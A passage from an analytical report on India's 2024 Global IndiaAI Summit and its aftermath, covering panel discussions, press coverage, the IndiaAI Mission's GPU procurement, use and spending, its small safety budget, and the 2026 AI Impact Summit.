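- **Sharad Sharma**, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT, warned that India could become a "digital colony". DPI alone would not give it strategic autonomy in AI, he said, so it also had to protect parts of its home market and fund industrial research at an early stage.
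- **Deepak Goel**, who leads MeitY's cyber laws division, wanted the law to hold organisations accountable for outcomes instead of punishing the technology. He pointed to the Information Technology Act, which already covers misinformation.

Sharma's warning challenged the government, since Vaishnaw had presented DPI as the model for AI that same morning. Goel's approach avoids rules that quickly go out of date, but it works best when a harm is visible and someone can trace it to a company. Aneja's labels and Ravindran's sector rules would apply before anyone got hurt. Ravindran later co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI at India's 2026 summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

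The panel therefore covered bias, opaque decisions, misinformation, privacy, jobs, unreliable systems and dependence on foreign technology. IndiaAI quoted Krishnan naming the fear that machines will surpass human intelligence, but the published accounts do not mention any panellist taking it up. They also do not mention AI's possible use in biological or cyber attacks, or tests of the most advanced models before release. The summaries are short, so someone may have raised these subjects, but they were clearly not the panel's main concern. This fits with Krishnan's view of Western fears.

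### Health, agriculture and public servants

The health session followed a consultation with Indian experts in June. Its participants warned that AI models from rich countries may work badly where diseases and health systems differ, according to MeitY's *GPAI Convening on Global Health and AI* (2024). They recommended local datasets, regular model audits, open-source models and a "playbook" for using AI in health care. Basant Garg of the National Health Authority said that private providers create about half of India's health records, so the duty to share data should not fall on government alone. The session was meant to reflect the whole Global South, but none of its twelve listed speakers represented another country's government.

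Chawla used the agriculture session to promote AgriStack, a government project that gives each farmer a digital identity linked to land, crops and benefits. He expected it to speed up loans and insurance claims. Sai Gole, co-founder of the startup Bharat Agri, said one model had taken 20 scientists four years and cost $2 million to $3 million, for just four datasets.

At the session on public servants, Tripathi said India had 16 officials for every 1,000 people, compared with 36 in the United States. He hoped AI could make up the difference without more hiring. Prakash Kumar, who runs a centre for digital government, was more cautious. He said many problems needed only simple IT and officials often filled in data without checking its quality.

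### The Global South and the idea of a new organisation

The last session of the first day, CAIGP, was supposed to identify ways for GPAI to help countries share AI resources. The official summaries record much support for this aim but no agreed mechanism. Mathieu Marcotte, director of GPAI's expert centre in Montreal, said bluntly that progress was slow because governments agree on solutions and then lack the political will to carry them out. Anirudh Suri, an investor, argued that developing countries would have little influence over AI rules until they had competitive AI industries. Rudra Chaudhuri of Carnegie India told the session about a Nigerian diplomat who had wanted to know what practical benefits AI could bring.

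The next morning, MeitY held its invitation-only round table for the Global South. Nine countries besides India took part. The organisers wrote that the delegates included people "at the level of Minister", but none of the seven they named has that title.

| Country | Delegate, as the organisers listed them |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Ciro Ferreira, foreign ministry (no rank given) |
| Cuba | Abel Aballe Despaigne, chargé d'affaires |
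| Malaysia | Mohamed Hairul bin Othman, digital ministry |
| Morocco | Not named |
| Namibia | Gabriel Sinimbo, high commissioner |
| Rwanda | Emile Mwepesi, second counsellor |
| Senegal | Not named |
| South Africa | Cedrick Crowley, chargé d'affaires |
| Sri Lanka | Priyanga Wickramasinghe, deputy high commissioner |

Five of the seven delegates had embassy titles, so they were probably in New Delhi already. Diplomats can state their governments' positions, but they rarely run AI policy at home. Only Brazil and Senegal belonged to GPAI, so the meeting did at least include countries outside the partnership.

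Krishnan wanted more countries from the Global South to join GPAI. Mahaveer Singhvi, a joint secretary at the foreign ministry, said more than 119 countries had not taken part in any global discussion on AI. Crowley complained that most AI forums were in the Global North. Cuba wanted countries to pool their resources and expertise, and Ferreira proposed a network of researchers. Sinimbo hoped AI could help Namibia fight desertification and improve medical diagnosis.

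IndiaAI's agenda already included the boldest idea, the "possibility of creating a new multilateral organisation" to give the Global South a voice. It was surprising for GPAI's chair to raise this a day after the partnership announced its new form with the OECD. A separate body would let developing countries set their own priorities, but it would need money and staff and would compete with GPAI for members that Krishnan was trying to recruit.

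Namibia supported a new organisation for the Global South. Morocco preferred a global one, arguing that AI's problems were not confined to developing countries. Malaysia wanted the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to make better use of its existing forums. The organisers recorded neither the other six countries' positions on the proposal nor a decision.

The organisers also did not include the proposal in their list of outcomes. They wrote instead that the Global South countries "acknowledged and appreciated" India's role in giving them a voice. None of the summaries of the nine countries' remarks includes such thanks, though the writers may have cut the diplomatic courtesies.

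## Afterwards: press coverage and what became of the announcements

### What the press led with

Most of the headlines came from Vaishnaw's opening speech, but editors picked different parts of it. Deccan Chronicle and The Indian Express led with the GPU purchase and the launch date. Mishra in Business Standard and the startup news site Inc42 led with the comparison to DPI. Inc42's headline suggested that startups would help build the new platform, but Vaishnaw had described them at the summit as its users.

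Deccan Chronicle and Mishra both reported the launch date, which the ministry had left out of its own account. Deccan Chronicle also quoted Vaishnaw saying that the team was still "working on setting the foundation", four months after the cabinet had approved the Mission.

News agencies covered the other speakers. In an article on OpenAI's offer, The Free Press Journal (2024) quoted Srinivas Narayanan as saying the company was "committed to backing India" so that Indian developers could build on its models. The article also confirms that he, not Krishnan, made the remarks on the cost of intelligence.

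PTI's article on the safety panel, which Rediff published, focuses on Krishnan's keynote. It opens with his view that people reasonably fear AI taking over but that India's opportunity outweighs the fear. It does not mention any of the panellists, so it leaves out Aneja's data cards and Ravindran's rules for each sector.

Coverage of the GPAI meeting relied most on the government. The Assam Tribune's *GPAI members hail India's leadership in global AI discourse* (2024), a report by the agency IANS, quotes no GPAI members. The praise for India comes from MeitY, and most of the rest paraphrases the ministers' declaration. The article contains no evidence for its headline, though members may well have thanked India.

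GPAI's ministers met again in Belgrade that December, and the partnership was still working under the same name in 2026.

### The launch and the first GPUs

Vaishnaw's deadline for launching the Mission was early October 2024. By then MeitY had started two of the Mission's main parts. It opened a competition for AI applications on 13 August and invited cloud companies to offer GPUs on 16 August, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), a reply to parliament. Vaishnaw met the deadline if "launch" meant starting work, but the Mission was months late if it meant GPUs that people could use, as Deccan Chronicle's headline implied.

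Nineteen companies responded to the tender and ten reached the price comparison. On 30 January 2025 Vaishnaw announced that the Mission had approved about 19,000 GPUs, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Empanels About 19,000 GPUs, Plans to Develop 6-8 LLMs*. The exact number was 18,693, nearly twice the target.

The companies already had 14,461 of those GPUs installed. The Mission could beat its target so quickly because it was mostly signing up chips that were already in Indian data centres. That still helped startups that could not afford the market price, but most of the GPUs in the total did not add to the country's computing power.

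By 6 March 2025 the government had made 10,000 GPUs available, according to PIB's *India's AI Revolution* (2025). The online portal where users apply for them opened the same month, eight months after Vaishnaw's speech. PIB also announced that India aimed to develop its own GPU within three to five years, something Sambit Sahu of Krutrim had asked for at the summit.

The average bid was about Rs 116 an hour, which MeitY put at 42% below the market rate. In March, the government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025), that it would pay up to 40% of the charge for eligible users. The full subsidy would bring the average down to about Rs 70, close to the Rs 65 that officials later advertised.

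Anyone training a large model pays more than the advertised average. veda.ng (2026), a personal website that compares official documents on the Mission, lists the lowest on-demand bids as Rs 153 an hour for an Nvidia H100 and Rs 323 for the newer B200. The full subsidy reduces these prices to about Rs 92 and Rs 194. The subsidized H100 price would still be less than half the $2.5 an hour that Yotta's Sunil Gupta had called affordable in July 2024.

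### GPUs approved, installed and used

Officials usually give the number of GPUs "onboarded", meaning those that private companies have agreed to offer through the Mission, possibly before installing them.

By June 2025 the Mission had approved 34,333 GPUs in two rounds of bidding, but companies had installed only a little over 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that Jio Platforms and the data centre company CtrlS had not yet deployed theirs. A year earlier, Jio's speaker on the computing panel had treated 10,000 GPUs as a bare minimum for India.

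The official GPU total kept rising. On 17 February 2026, Vaishnaw said that India had 38,000 GPUs and would add 20,000 "in the coming weeks", according to PIB's *India’s AI Moment* (2026). Five weeks later, Jitin Prasada told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the total was 38,231 (IANS, 2026), so the promised chips had evidently not arrived.

In between, Abhishek Singh had spoken of about 62,000 GPUs, according to *MeitY’s Abhishek Singh* (Priyadarshini, 2026). He was talking about what India had, so he may have included chips outside the Mission or some of those Vaishnaw had just promised. Prasada's figure is safer because he gave it to parliament and it refers only to the Mission.

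Far fewer GPUs were in use. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, put the number at 15,114 in February, with just over 300 users. According to veda.ng, the Economic Times reported lower figures from a letter IndiaAI sent to the companies that had committed GPUs. Of the 33,099 committed, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users, who were using 7,418. Takshashila may have counted assigned chips as chips in use, which would explain part of the gap. On either count, more than half of the Mission's GPUs had no user.

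By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and granted them 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is equivalent to about ten days of continuous use of 38,231 GPUs.

The official total of GPU hours is almost certainly incomplete, and it probably excludes the companies building foundation models. One of them, the startup Sarvam AI, got 4,096 H100s for six months to train its models, according to press reports cited by veda.ng. That alone comes to about 18 million GPU hours. If the total does exclude these companies, the remaining users needed very little GPU time.

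Of the 190 projects the government had approved by March, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to startups and small firms, and 27 to academics and researchers.

Takshashila suspected that bureaucracy was keeping users away. Startups, for example, need official recognition and proof of experience in AI to apply. This may explain why IndiaAI had assigned so few GPUs, but not why users who had already been approved left about 5,200 of the assigned GPUs idle. The doubts about demand that Amlan Mohanty had reported before the summit now look justified.

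In October 2026 a senior official acknowledged that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government was likely to encourage the successful bidders to sell computing time worldwide at commercial rates until Indian demand picked up.

At the same time, MeitY was preparing to add another 10,000 GPUs. It would buy five years of computing time from the winning companies and pass it on to users as they applied. Taxpayers would therefore bear the cost of any unused time, whereas under the scheme Singh had outlined in July 2024, the government paid only when someone used the chips.

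The change guarantees a buyer, which makes it much safer for someone to invest first, as Gupta had wanted. But the Mission already had plenty of idle chips by then, so another 10,000 would help mainly if they were newer or better suited to what users wanted.

### Spending and the other pillars

The Mission spent very little in its first two years. Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published the spending figures in a March 2026 report on MeitY's budget.

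| Financial year | Original budget (Rs crore) | Revised budget (Rs crore) | Spent (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 by 31 December |
| 2026–27 | 1,000.00 | – | – |

By the end of 2025 the Mission had spent Rs 276 crore, less than 3% of its budget, with more than a third of its five years gone. MeitY told the committee that it had needed time to set up institutions, consult people and write guidelines. Low demand probably contributed too, since the government paid nothing for idle GPUs under the original scheme.

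The slow start reduced the programme's later funding. MeitY asked for Rs 2,000 crore for 2026–27 and got half, and told the committee that the finance ministry considers past spending. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) reports that committee members also complained about delays in procuring the 10,000 GPUs. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the 38,000 GPUs the programme advertised, unless the members meant chips that the government owned or that people were using.

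By August 2026 the government had ordered a large AI computing system of its own for a state data centre in Delhi. The Mission's targets include 3,000 GPUs under direct government control.

The next table compares each pillar's five-year budget and main targets with later results. The targets come from the first committee report, and the budgets come from a second one that month, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

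| Pillar | Budget (Rs crore) | Target | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563 | 10,000 or more GPUs | IANS, March 2026: 38,231 onboarded |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971 | 15 to 20 models | ANI, August 2026: 20 proposals selected |
| Datasets Platform | 200 | A single platform, with data units in 50 ministries | PIB, February 2026: 7,541 datasets online |
| Application Development | 689 | 25 projects for the public sector | ANI, August 2026: 20 tools deployed |
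| FutureSkills | 883 | 570 data and AI labs | veda.ng, February 2026: 27 labs open |
| Startup Financing | 1,943 | Funding for 1,050 startups | veda.ng, August 2026: a European programme for ten startups |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20 | An AI Safety Institute, tools and checklists | MeitY, February 2025: eight projects selected |

Application development has one of the better records among the summit's announcements. The competition that opened in August 2024 set 13 problems in health care, agriculture, governance, climate and disasters, and learning disabilities. It drew 900 submissions. A year after the summit, the government had approved 30 AI applications, according to SiliconIndia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*. By August 2026, 11 competitions and hackathons had led to 62 prototypes and 20 tools in use at public institutions.

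Twenty tools is close to the target of 25, if officials count both in the same way. But the government's reply to parliament gives no results for the 20, and a tool can be in use without being useful, as Alpan Raval's account of his tuberculosis software had shown at the summit.

The Innovation Centre has also produced models. Sarvam AI released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the larger just above the Mission's target of 100 billion. Other companies released models for speech and video. The programme is broader than the government first planned. In January 2025, Vaishnaw spoke of helping to develop six to eight language models, while the 20 proposals include 12 large multimodal models and eight small language models.

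Startup financing is harder to assess. The budget matches the figure Amitabh Kant gave at the summit, but in February 2025 MeitY was still consulting on how to distribute the money, and the programme for ten startups in Europe can hardly have used much of it.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argued that the government should spend more on data because India's real advantage is its many languages. He also argued that computing gets cheaper every year without any help from India, while GPUs lose their value within a few years. The datasets pillar gets less than 2% of the budget and computing gets 44%.

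The idle GPUs and Ganesh Ramakrishnan's remarks at the summit about languages with little data both strengthen his case. But a startup that needs to train a model this year cannot wait for prices to fall, and data is of little use to a company that cannot afford to train on it. The stronger argument is that the Mission had more chips than it could find users for, while its budget for data was small from the start.

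### Safety: a small budget and late guidelines

Krishnan had sounded less hurried even before the summit missed Chandrasekhar's deadline for a draft framework. According to Inc42's *India’s AI Regulations Won’t Deter Innovation* (2024), he said India might gain from regulating later than other countries because it could learn from their mistakes. The government had also recently withdrawn an advisory, opposed by industry, that asked platforms to get official approval before releasing "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models.

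India issued its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026). They came sixteen months after Chandrasekhar's deadline and were national guidelines, not a draft for international debate.

The government's description of its policy also changed. In March 2025 PIB wrote that India was avoiding "overregulation" and would not rely on legislation alone, and that the government would also pay universities to develop technical protection against deepfakes, privacy risks and cyberattacks. This is closer to what Krishnan and Deepak Goel said on the safety panel than to what Chandrasekhar had promised.

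By February 2025 the Mission had selected eight projects on responsible AI, covering much the same subjects as the panel. The National Institute of Technology in Raipur is working on bias in health care systems, and a group from several institutes in Delhi and Dharwad is working on privacy. IIT Jodhpur is studying "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. CivicDataLab, whose Gaurav Godhwani had at the summit criticised the quality of Indian datasets, is building a toolkit that lets the public help audit algorithms.

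These are sensible projects, but the safety pillar has only Rs 20.46 crore for five years, or about $2.5 million. That is 0.2% of the Mission's budget and a fifth of what the government set aside for overheads and contingencies. The reported subsidy for Sarvam's computing, Rs 98.68 crore, is nearly five times as much.

The pillar's targets also include an AI Safety Institute. Testing the most advanced models takes specialist staff and a lot of computing time, and $2.5 million would not pay for much of either. The institute could do more if it used the Mission's idle GPUs and worked with university researchers, though the same budget also has to cover the eight projects.

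### The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026

The government returned to Bharat Mandapam for the India AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. MeitY organised it and described it to the parliamentary committee as a way to show India's AI work to the world and attract investment under the IndiaAI Mission.

The 2026 summit was much bigger than the 2024 one, which drew 2,000 people in person over two days, by the organisers' count. PIB claimed that over 20 heads of state, 60 ministers and 500 "global AI leaders" attended in 2026. It published those numbers on the second of the five days, so they may include guests who had not yet arrived.

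The subjects had changed less than the scale. The organisers grouped them under three principles (people, planet and progress) and seven themes, which they called "chakras". The 2024 summit had already held sessions on skills, safe and trusted AI, shared access to AI resources, and applications for social good. The main additions were AI in scientific research and the resources, including energy, that large AI systems consume.

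The government also had more to show at the later summit, in 2026, including Indian models and casebooks describing over 170 AI tools already in use. PIB wrote that many of the Indian models had scored better than leading international systems on "multiple parameters", but it did not name the models or the tests. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in Indian AI over the next two years.

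MeitY told the committee that the summit had affected the Mission's spending plans but did not say what the summit cost. A ministry representative said startups had been able to exhibit at little or no charge, and promised to be more careful next time about "who gets how much space and why".
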